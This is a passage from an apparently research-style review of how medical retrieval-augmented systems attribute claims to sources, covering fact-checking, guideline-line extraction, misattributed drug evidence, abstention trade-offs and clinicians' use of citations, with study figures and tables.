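The method also raised scores on an automated test of guideline adherence for all 16 models tried, but GPT-4o gained more when asked to criticise and revise its own answer (2.9 points against 1.1). Checking and rewriting took around ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

Atomic fact-checking does little to separate sources, because the system checks each fact against newly retrieved passages. A fact that GPT-4o remembered will pass if any guideline passage agrees with it. In testing, the new search caught more errors than reusing the passages originally retrieved for the answer, so it suits the goal of a correct answer. Tracing where the answer came from requires checking it against the original passages.

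The system can also link each fact to a guideline passage, and GPT-4o's first choice of passage was correct in 75% of cases. These links are useful for a clinician who wants to verify a dose, but they are citations added afterwards, like those Wallat and colleagues described.

### Answers that copy the guideline

Another approach is to stop the model from writing the answer. In the system that *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) found most reliable, the model first picks a guideline. It then receives that guideline with its lines numbered and returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question. A program prints those lines, so every word of the answer comes from the guideline.

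Three clinicians rated the answers to 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital, comparing line selection with a prompt that asked for the smallest safe set of sentences. Both methods used GPT-OSS-120B.

| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
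| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Line selection looks safer because leaving out a step is usually more dangerous than including an unnecessary one, but its answers were long, averaging 109 words compared with 39 for the reference answers. On national guidelines of about 5,000 words, GPT-5 mini selected 441 words on average where the reference answer had 28. At that length, a clinician in a hurry may save little time over opening the guideline. The automatic scores favour line selection because the hospital's reference answers consisted of selected guideline lines, though the clinicians rated the answers without seeing the references.

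Copying removes invented text, but memory can still influence which lines the model chooses. Another of the team's methods deliberately uses memory to choose them. One model drafts an answer from memory, and a second picks the guideline sentences that support or correct the draft. On the long national guidelines, this method recovered the largest share of the reference answers' medical terms for all three models. The printed sentences come from the guideline, but the draft may have steered the second model away from a recommendation that the first didn't remember. Deleting a line and asking again would not reveal this, but a tester could compare the selected lines with those a clinician would choose.

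Extraction also can't answer a question that the guideline doesn't cover. When the recommendations for a patient's two conditions conflict, it can print both but can't reconcile them.

### Looking inside the model

Alteration tests treat the model as a closed box. With access to a model's internal values, researchers can look for the influence of a passage directly. The simplest measure removes one passage and compares how probable the claim is with and without it:

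influence of passage i = log P(claim | all passages) − log P(claim | all except passage i)

A value near zero means the claim doesn't depend on that passage alone. Another passage may have the same information, as with the two guidelines that limit metformin to 1,000 mg.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, list several methods of this kind, based on gradients, hidden states or changes to the context. They regard these as better evidence of where a claim came from than a support check, but note that many are expensive, need full access to the model and miss subtle influences when they remove whole sentences. They give no error rates for them. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a cheaper method that scores each sentence of a clinical summary by how much attention the model paid to the source. In one of its examples, a supported sentence scored 0.027 and two partly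 supported sentences scored 0.023 and 0.020, which leaves little room for a reliable cut-off.

van Dort and Heuss studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides to add a citation. They asked simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much of the difference in the model's tendency to cite came with them:

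score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Each term is the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the citation, and 0 means they had no effect.

The decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document, and much less on the model's representation of the answer. The model therefore seems to choose citations partly in parallel with producing the answer. This fits Khan and Bhuyan's finding that a few copied words could move a citation to another passage, and it would also explain how a model can attach a suitable citation to something it remembered.

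Adjusting the components responsible worked well on simple questions and poorly on harder ones. Strengthening them by 20% recovered over 90% of missing citations, and weakening another set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unjustified ones. On questions that needed several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The experiments used one small model and general-knowledge questions, and they measured how well researchers can control citations. They didn't measure how often an internal signal would assign a medical claim to the wrong source, which a developer would need to know before relying on such a signal.

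### Real evidence about the wrong drug

A claim can pass every step of the test and still be wrong for the patient. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes answers that present real evidence about one drug as evidence about another. Suppose a clinician asks about a newly approved SGLT2 inhibitor, and the search returns the DAPA-CKD trial of dapagliflozin. The answer says that the new drug lowered the rate of kidney events by 44%. The trial and the figure are real. The claim would not appear in a closed-book answer, and if a tester changed the figure in the passage to 30%, the answer would probably change to match. The test would correctly classify the content as retrieved, even though nobody had shown that the new drug had this effect.

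Under the most difficult conditions in their controlled test, 13 models made this error in 8% to 87% of their answers. Models with extra medical training did no better, and one made it in 86.7% of its answers. In a deployed system, Caruzzo and colleagues found the error for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, and for 13.6% of pairs with recently approved drugs. The higher rate for new drugs makes sense because few papers cover them, so the search returns many papers about related drugs.

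When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the documents, the misattribution disappeared, but the models made up evidence instead. A better search filter would therefore not be enough, because the system must also recognise when it has no evidence for the drug in question. An extra check on whether the cited evidence concerns the right drug caught 98.7% of the cases, and 97.0% of the cases it flagged were real. Caruzzo and colleagues say no existing evaluation framework includes this check.

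In one of SourceCheckup's examples, GPT-4 recommended a starting charge of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator and cited a source that discussed only the newer type, which uses less energy. Models can also confuse drugs when they answer without retrieval. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examined 70 answers in which models treated invented drugs as real. In 79% of them, the model gave the invented drug the properties of a real one, often by treating the invented name as a brand name.

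Splitting an answer into claims can hide an error if the claims lose their subject. For example, "lowered the rate of kidney events by 44%" matches the trial report, but "the new drug lowered the rate of kidney events by 44% in adults with chronic kidney disease" does not. A careful claim also names the dose and the patient group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found between 3 and 12 claims per model that applied a recommendation to a wider group than its quote did. These were rare compared with missing details.

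### Claims that a graph does not contain

When the retrieved source is a knowledge graph, the support check compares each claim with the graph's triples. A missing triple is weak evidence against a claim, because graphs are incomplete. *Faithful by Design* (2026) describes a lookup in a graph of PubMed papers that returned two papers for the cancer drug trastuzumab and none for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab, two of the most widely used cancer drugs. The graph's coverage ended in 2020, and its extraction had missed many variants of drug names. A checker that relied on this graph would mark true statements about pembrolizumab or bevacizumab as unsupported.

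The choice of graph can change an answer's score. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) combines a check against text with a signal from a knowledge graph. The hallucination rate it measured differed by nine percentage points between a graph that covered 62.7% of the entities in its test questions and one that covered 94.2%. Giving the graph less weight where its coverage was poor raised agreement with human reviewers on the disputed claims from 63.4% to 69.8%.

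LGKC is a coverage measure that has a language model state facts about drugs and counts how many of them a graph confirms. To audit it, the team drew 200 claims at random from those the graph did not support, according to manuscript passages that a reader quoted on Hypothes.is, a public annotation site. GPT-4o compared each claim with PubMed abstracts and put it in one of four categories, according to whether the relationship exists in the literature and, if it does, why the graph might lack it. Claude repeated the sorting and agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.657). However, two models can make the same mistake, and the quoted passages mention no human check. They also give no counts for the categories, so they don't show how many of the missing claims were true.

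Other studies have estimated that share for different kinds of claim. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) examined facts that two models had extracted from documents and that a benchmark marked as wrong. AI judges found that the documents supported 20.5% of one model's supposedly wrong facts and 15.8% of the other's, but the benchmark's answer key had omitted them. Counting those facts as correct would raise the first model's precision from 0.42 to 0.54.

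In an early study outside medicine, *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), reviewers examined 40 statements that the retrieved text did not support and found that only 19 were false. Most of the others needed some background knowledge to verify, and in several cases the search had returned irrelevant text. Similarly, in cardiology, Masimov and colleagues found that 235 of the 606 claims their checker rejected agreed with the guideline.

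"Unsupported" should therefore mean only that the retrieved source doesn't contain the claim. In the worked example, all three unsupported claims are true, and the one about vitamin B12 would be useful to a patient who takes metformin for years. To check whether such a claim is true, the tester has to look beyond the retrieved text, for example in PubMed or another guideline. Even if the tester finds the claim there, the model still supplied it, because it didn't have that document when it wrote the answer.

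## Should a system fill gaps from the model's memory?

Information a model adds from memory can be true and useful, like the remark about vitamin B12 in the worked example, or it can be false or out of date. The developer therefore has to decide which additions to show the reader.

### Three policies

A strict system answers only from the retrieved evidence and abstains when that evidence is insufficient. This makes most sense for advice that has changed recently or differs between hospitals. For a patient with an eGFR of 25, a model answering from memory might apply the 2020 threshold and withhold an SGLT2 inhibitor, while a strict system with the current guideline would recommend one. A hospital can correct a strict system by replacing a document, but it can't edit what the model learned in training.

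A labelling system fills the gaps and marks what it added. For the patient at 38, it could link the metformin dose to the guideline and mark the remark about vitamin B12 as the model's own knowledge. When a search finds no support for a fact, a model may leave it out, as Llama seemed to do in the study by Kim and colleagues. Labelled additions could restore such facts and show a clinician what still needs checking.

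Under a free policy, the model weighs the retrieved text against its memory and chooses which to use. The main argument for this policy is that documents can be wrong, and the models in *RAG-Stress* adopted fewer false statements when they could overrule their documents. The disadvantage is that readers can't tell which claims have a source without a claim-by-claim test like the one described above.

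### What abstention costs

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) presents CORA, a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines, a textbook and case reports. After each search, a language model rated the evidence as sufficient or insufficient. If it was insufficient, the system searched again, up to three rounds in total. The model rated the evidence sufficient for 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions (45.5%) and 437 of 998 questions based on recent case reports (43.8%). With the same searches and ratings, a system that answered only when the evidence was rated sufficient would have left more than half of the questions unanswered.

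Many of the withheld answers would have been right. GPT-5 answered 92.7% of the 2,207 exam questions correctly without documents. If it managed only 80% on the other 2,648, abstaining on all of them would prevent about 530 wrong answers and withhold about 2,100 right ones. With unfamiliar material, abstaining would withhold fewer right answers for each wrong one it prevented. On the recent case reports, GPT-5 scored 77.1% without documents, and the weakest model, Gemma 3, scored 37.5%.

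Commercial tools abstain far less often than this. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions in the NYU study. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* tested Prof. Valmed, a chatbot with the European Union's mark of conformity, on 130 questions, each asked four times. It refused 2.3% of the time. Of its answers, 6.9% were wrong and 14.6% were inaccurate. Refusing more often might have prevented some of those errors, but only if the system could identify which answers were weak.

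*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested a system on general-knowledge questions with misleading evidence. A trained critic estimated how risky the evidence for each question was, and the system declined to answer those with the riskiest evidence. The paper reports accuracy on the questions answered, which the last two columns below convert to answers per 100 questions asked.

| Questions answered | Accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers |
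|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.6% | 53 | 47 |
| 80% | 62.0% | 50 | 30 |
| 50% | 78.0% | 39 | 11 |

The first 20 refusals removed 17 wrong answers and only three right ones. The next 30 removed 19 wrong answers and about 11 right ones. An ordinary relevance score was a much worse guide to when to refuse, because the system was often confident when the evidence was misleading.

Models left to decide for themselves sometimes answer when they should abstain and abstain when they should answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The model abstained on five of those 38, and on two questions that it should have answered. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a general test, Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, declined 25.9% of questions although the answer was in its documents.

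Evidence that is related to the question but too general to answer it is a particular problem. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that lacked the answer entirely with pages that gave only the broader family it belongs to. Pages without the answer raised three small models' abstention rate by 28.5 points compared with answering from memory, but the family pages raised it by only 14.7 points. A medical equivalent would be a passage about SGLT2 inhibitors as a class when the question is about the dose of one of them.

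A system can often answer part of a question instead of refusing all of it. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that judges each claim and can answer fully, answer in part, report a conflict or abstain. Under the paper's approximate labels, 156 of the 314 development questions warranted a full answer and 143 a partial answer. For the patient at 38, a partial answer could give the metformin dose and state that the retrieved text doesn't cover SGLT2 inhibitors.

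A strict system can also try a second source before abstaining, as Prabha and colleagues' hybrid did by falling back on the passage system's answer. But abstention offers little protection against misleading evidence. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes an experiment in which telling small models to abstain helped when the documents lacked the answer, but not when they pointed to a wrong one.

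### Writing the missing passages

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Retrieval to Generation*, fill gaps before the model answers. Their system, MedRGAG, works in five steps.

1. It searches medical textbooks and Wikipedia separately, takes the same number of passages from each, and reranks them to get the best five.
2. GPT-4o mini summarises what is useful in each passage, or writes "No useful information".
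3. GPT-4o mini compares the summaries with the question and names the three most important missing topics.
4. Llama-3.1-8B writes a background document of up to 256 tokens on each topic, and two more from the question alone. The instructions forbid it to guess the answer.
5. GPT-4o mini lists what the question requires, matches all ten documents to that list and picks up to five. A small model, the reader, then answers from them.

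The team tested three readers on five sets of medical questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. MedRAG is a standard passage-search system, and MedGENIE uses only generated documents.

| What the reader received | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60.9 | 66.6 | 56.9 |
| Retrieved passages (MedRAG) | 62.4 | 66.4 | 59.8 |
| Generated documents (MedGENIE) | 67.8 | 68.8 | 66.1 |
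| Both (MedRGAG) | 71.1 | 71.4 | 69.3 |

Averaged over the reader models, MedRGAG scored 7.8 percentage points higher than MedRAG and 3.1 points higher than MedGENIE. The paper reports these gains as 12.5% and 4.5%, which are relative improvements. It also reports a "more than 15% absolute gain" over answering from the question alone, but that figure is relative too, and the absolute gain is 9.1 points.

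Most of the improvement came from the generated text. On MedQA, the Qwen reader scored 62.4% with no documents, 63.5% with retrieved passages only, 72.9% with generated documents only and 75.6% with both. The gain may be due more to the helper models than to filling gaps. GPT-4o mini, which named the missing topics and chose the documents, has more medical knowledge than the readers. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's test, it scored 82.7% from memory on a sample of MedQA questions, higher than any MedRGAG reader scored on the full set. Part of the gain could therefore come from a strong model steering a weak one towards the answer, and a developer with access to the strong model could ask it directly.

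The paper's example shows how this can happen. A young man has a mutation in the NF2 gene, and the question is which condition he is at risk of. The correct option is meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. One retrieved textbook passage already stated that people with this mutation are at risk of meningiomas, but GPT-4o mini still listed this risk as a missing topic, and its notes on choosing documents put evidence for meningioma first.

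MedRGAG also removes the information that a labelling system would need, because the reader's prompt places generated and retrieved documents together under the heading "Retrieved Documents". A support check against the reader's input would pass a claim that Llama had made up, since the claim would be in that input. The team measured the accuracy of the final answers but not of the generated documents. Rerankers can make matters worse because, as the team notes, they tend to score generated text above retrieved text. MedRGAG's selection step chose more retrieved passages than the rerankers did, except on MedQA. Marking each generated document would be easy, though the reader might then rely on those documents less and lose some of the gain.

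### Letting the sources compete

*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) keeps the sources separate by having the same model answer the question three times, once from memory, once from a fixed collection of medical texts and once from a web search. Another call to the model then acts as a verifier. It receives the three answers with their evidence, and a high, medium or low quality rating for the web sources. It can accept a consensus, choose one of the three answers or request another search.

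Two further checks apply when the web answer disagrees with the others. The override guard accepts the web answer only if the web evidence addresses the disagreement directly, comes from credible sources, explicitly supports the conclusion and shows why the competing answer is less suitable. The challenge audit addresses the opposite risk, that memory and the fixed collection give the same answer because both are out of date. It re-examines that shared answer when the web evidence against it is strong. If the conflict remains, the system runs a limited search on the disputed point.

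The table shows scores out of 100 for two models. The passage-search columns use MedRAG with keyword search.

| Test | o3-mini: memory | Passage search | CLEAR | Qwen-3.5-9B: memory | Passage search | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 92.4 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| PubMedQA (questions from abstracts) | 79.4 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| NEJM-QA (specialist exams) | 84.1 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 73.7 |
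| MedRBench (published cases) | 71.3 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 61.1 | 58.2 | 74.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.3 | 30.5 | 24.2 | 31.8 | 25.9 | 34.4 |

With o3-mini, CLEAR answered four more questions correctly than memory alone on MedQA and six more on NEJM-QA, which could be chance. When o3-mini used only web evidence, it fell to 87.8% on MedQA and 78.3% on NEJM-QA, so keeping memory as an option did prevent a loss. Qwen gained far more, but GPT-4o ran the web searches, so some of Qwen's gain may come from a stronger model's choice of evidence.

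The extra search probably contributed less than the paper suggests. With Qwen, it raised the combined score on the three multiple-choice tests from 77.2% to 78.1%, a gain of 22 correct answers out of 2,428 questions. But the system ran the search 123 times and accepted a revised answer only 12 times. Unless the search also changed answers in some other way, at least ten of the 22 must come from variation between runs.

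On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score by nine points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra evidence interfered with already good answers. They report that a version with more planned searching recovered the loss, but its scores match the memory scores to four decimal places for both models. Either that version returned the answers from memory unchanged or someone copied the numbers by mistake.

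The team also audited what the searches had retrieved, which few studies do. They found no test questions with their options or answers, but they did find some of the documents from which the test makers had written the questions. With o3-mini, the web search had retrieved the source abstract for 42.4% of PubMedQA questions, and the original case report for 60.4% of MedRBench's diagnosis cases and 75.0% of its treatment cases. The rates for Qwen were similar.

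Wang and colleagues regard finding a question's source as what a good search should do, and they note that keyword search found it for 55.0% of PubMedQA questions. That is fair for PubMedQA, which asks what the research shows. But MedRBench presents a patient whose case report states the diagnosis, and a new patient has no such report. CLEAR's largest gains were on MedRBench, so they may overstate its value in a clinic. Separate scores for the cases whose source the search did not find would show by how much.

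### Do clinicians use source labels?

No published study appears to have tested labels that mark text as the model's own, but research on citations gives some idea of their possible effects. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them CORA's answer with its cited passages. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of that gain may come from thinking again. The table covers the cases where the physician and CORA first disagreed and one of them was right.

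| First answers | Physician's final choice | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

If a label reading "not from a source" had the same effect as a missing citation, physicians would reject most wrong additions but also ignore about two-thirds of the right ones. That would be worthwhile for doses but not for harmless background information. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were few wrong answers and the team did not assign citations at random. The study also required physicians to judge every citation, which they don't have to do in a busy clinic.

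People check less in ordinary use. Clinicians in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying about 70% of their AI-drafted documentation, and those who trusted the tools more checked less completely. In *The Verification Gap*, a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, over half (54.2%) said they would go on using an AI-generated text after finding one invented reference in it, and 26.5% said they would verify all the rest. Feng and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see answers with or without citations, and OpenEvidence came first either way. The doctors hardly agreed on which answers were easier to verify (weighted kappa 0.09).

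Labels that make checking quick may work better. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians could click a sentence in a summary of a patient's record to see its source. They gave the design 86 out of 100 for usability and reported that checking took less effort. The study did not measure whether they caught more errors.

The model shouldn't write the labels itself. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to cite a PubMed number for every clinical claim, produced 577 different numbers. All belonged to real papers, but 78.9% of those papers came from unrelated fields. Labels are more reliable if they come from a separate check of each claim against the retrieved text. With such a check, a sensible default is to withhold unsourced doses and thresholds and to label other additions.

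### Accurate sentences that mislead

An answer can give a patient the wrong idea even when every sentence has a source. For *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a 2025 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wong, Ali and colleagues put 178 health queries to Google's AI Overview and to Perplexity, an AI search engine. Doctors dispute the existence of 13 of the conditions they asked about. When the query was just the condition's name, both systems always mentioned the dispute. When the query asked for its symptoms, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%, although the cited pages often discussed it.

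The team also asked about 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers about complications and 5% of Perplexity's mentioned how rare the complications were, and 6% and 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits. Asking why a procedure was "safe" led to largely different sources than asking why it was "dangerous". On average, only 16% of the pages that Google cited for either question were cited for both. In another case, Google described a rise in undiagnosed diabetes from 10.3% to 11.6% as a "significant increase". In the source, this meant statistically significant, but a patient would probably take it to mean large.

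The percentages are rough because GPT-4o did the labelling, with spot checks by the team, and the disputed conditions gave only 26 symptom queries. Both systems have also changed since. The underlying problem does not depend on the model's age, because a true list of complications passes when each claim is checked separately.

No outside reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but Wong and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that search engines should give patients links instead of generated text. They agree that links are better than the AI answers they tested, but argue that many patients lack the time or knowledge to combine several dense pages. The second is that a system should return what the user asked for, since a patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits. They reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, and that one-sided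 answers reinforce those beliefs.

A strict system could add much of the missing context without using the model's memory. A page that lists a procedure's complications often gives their rates too, so the system can include the rates even if the patient didn't ask.
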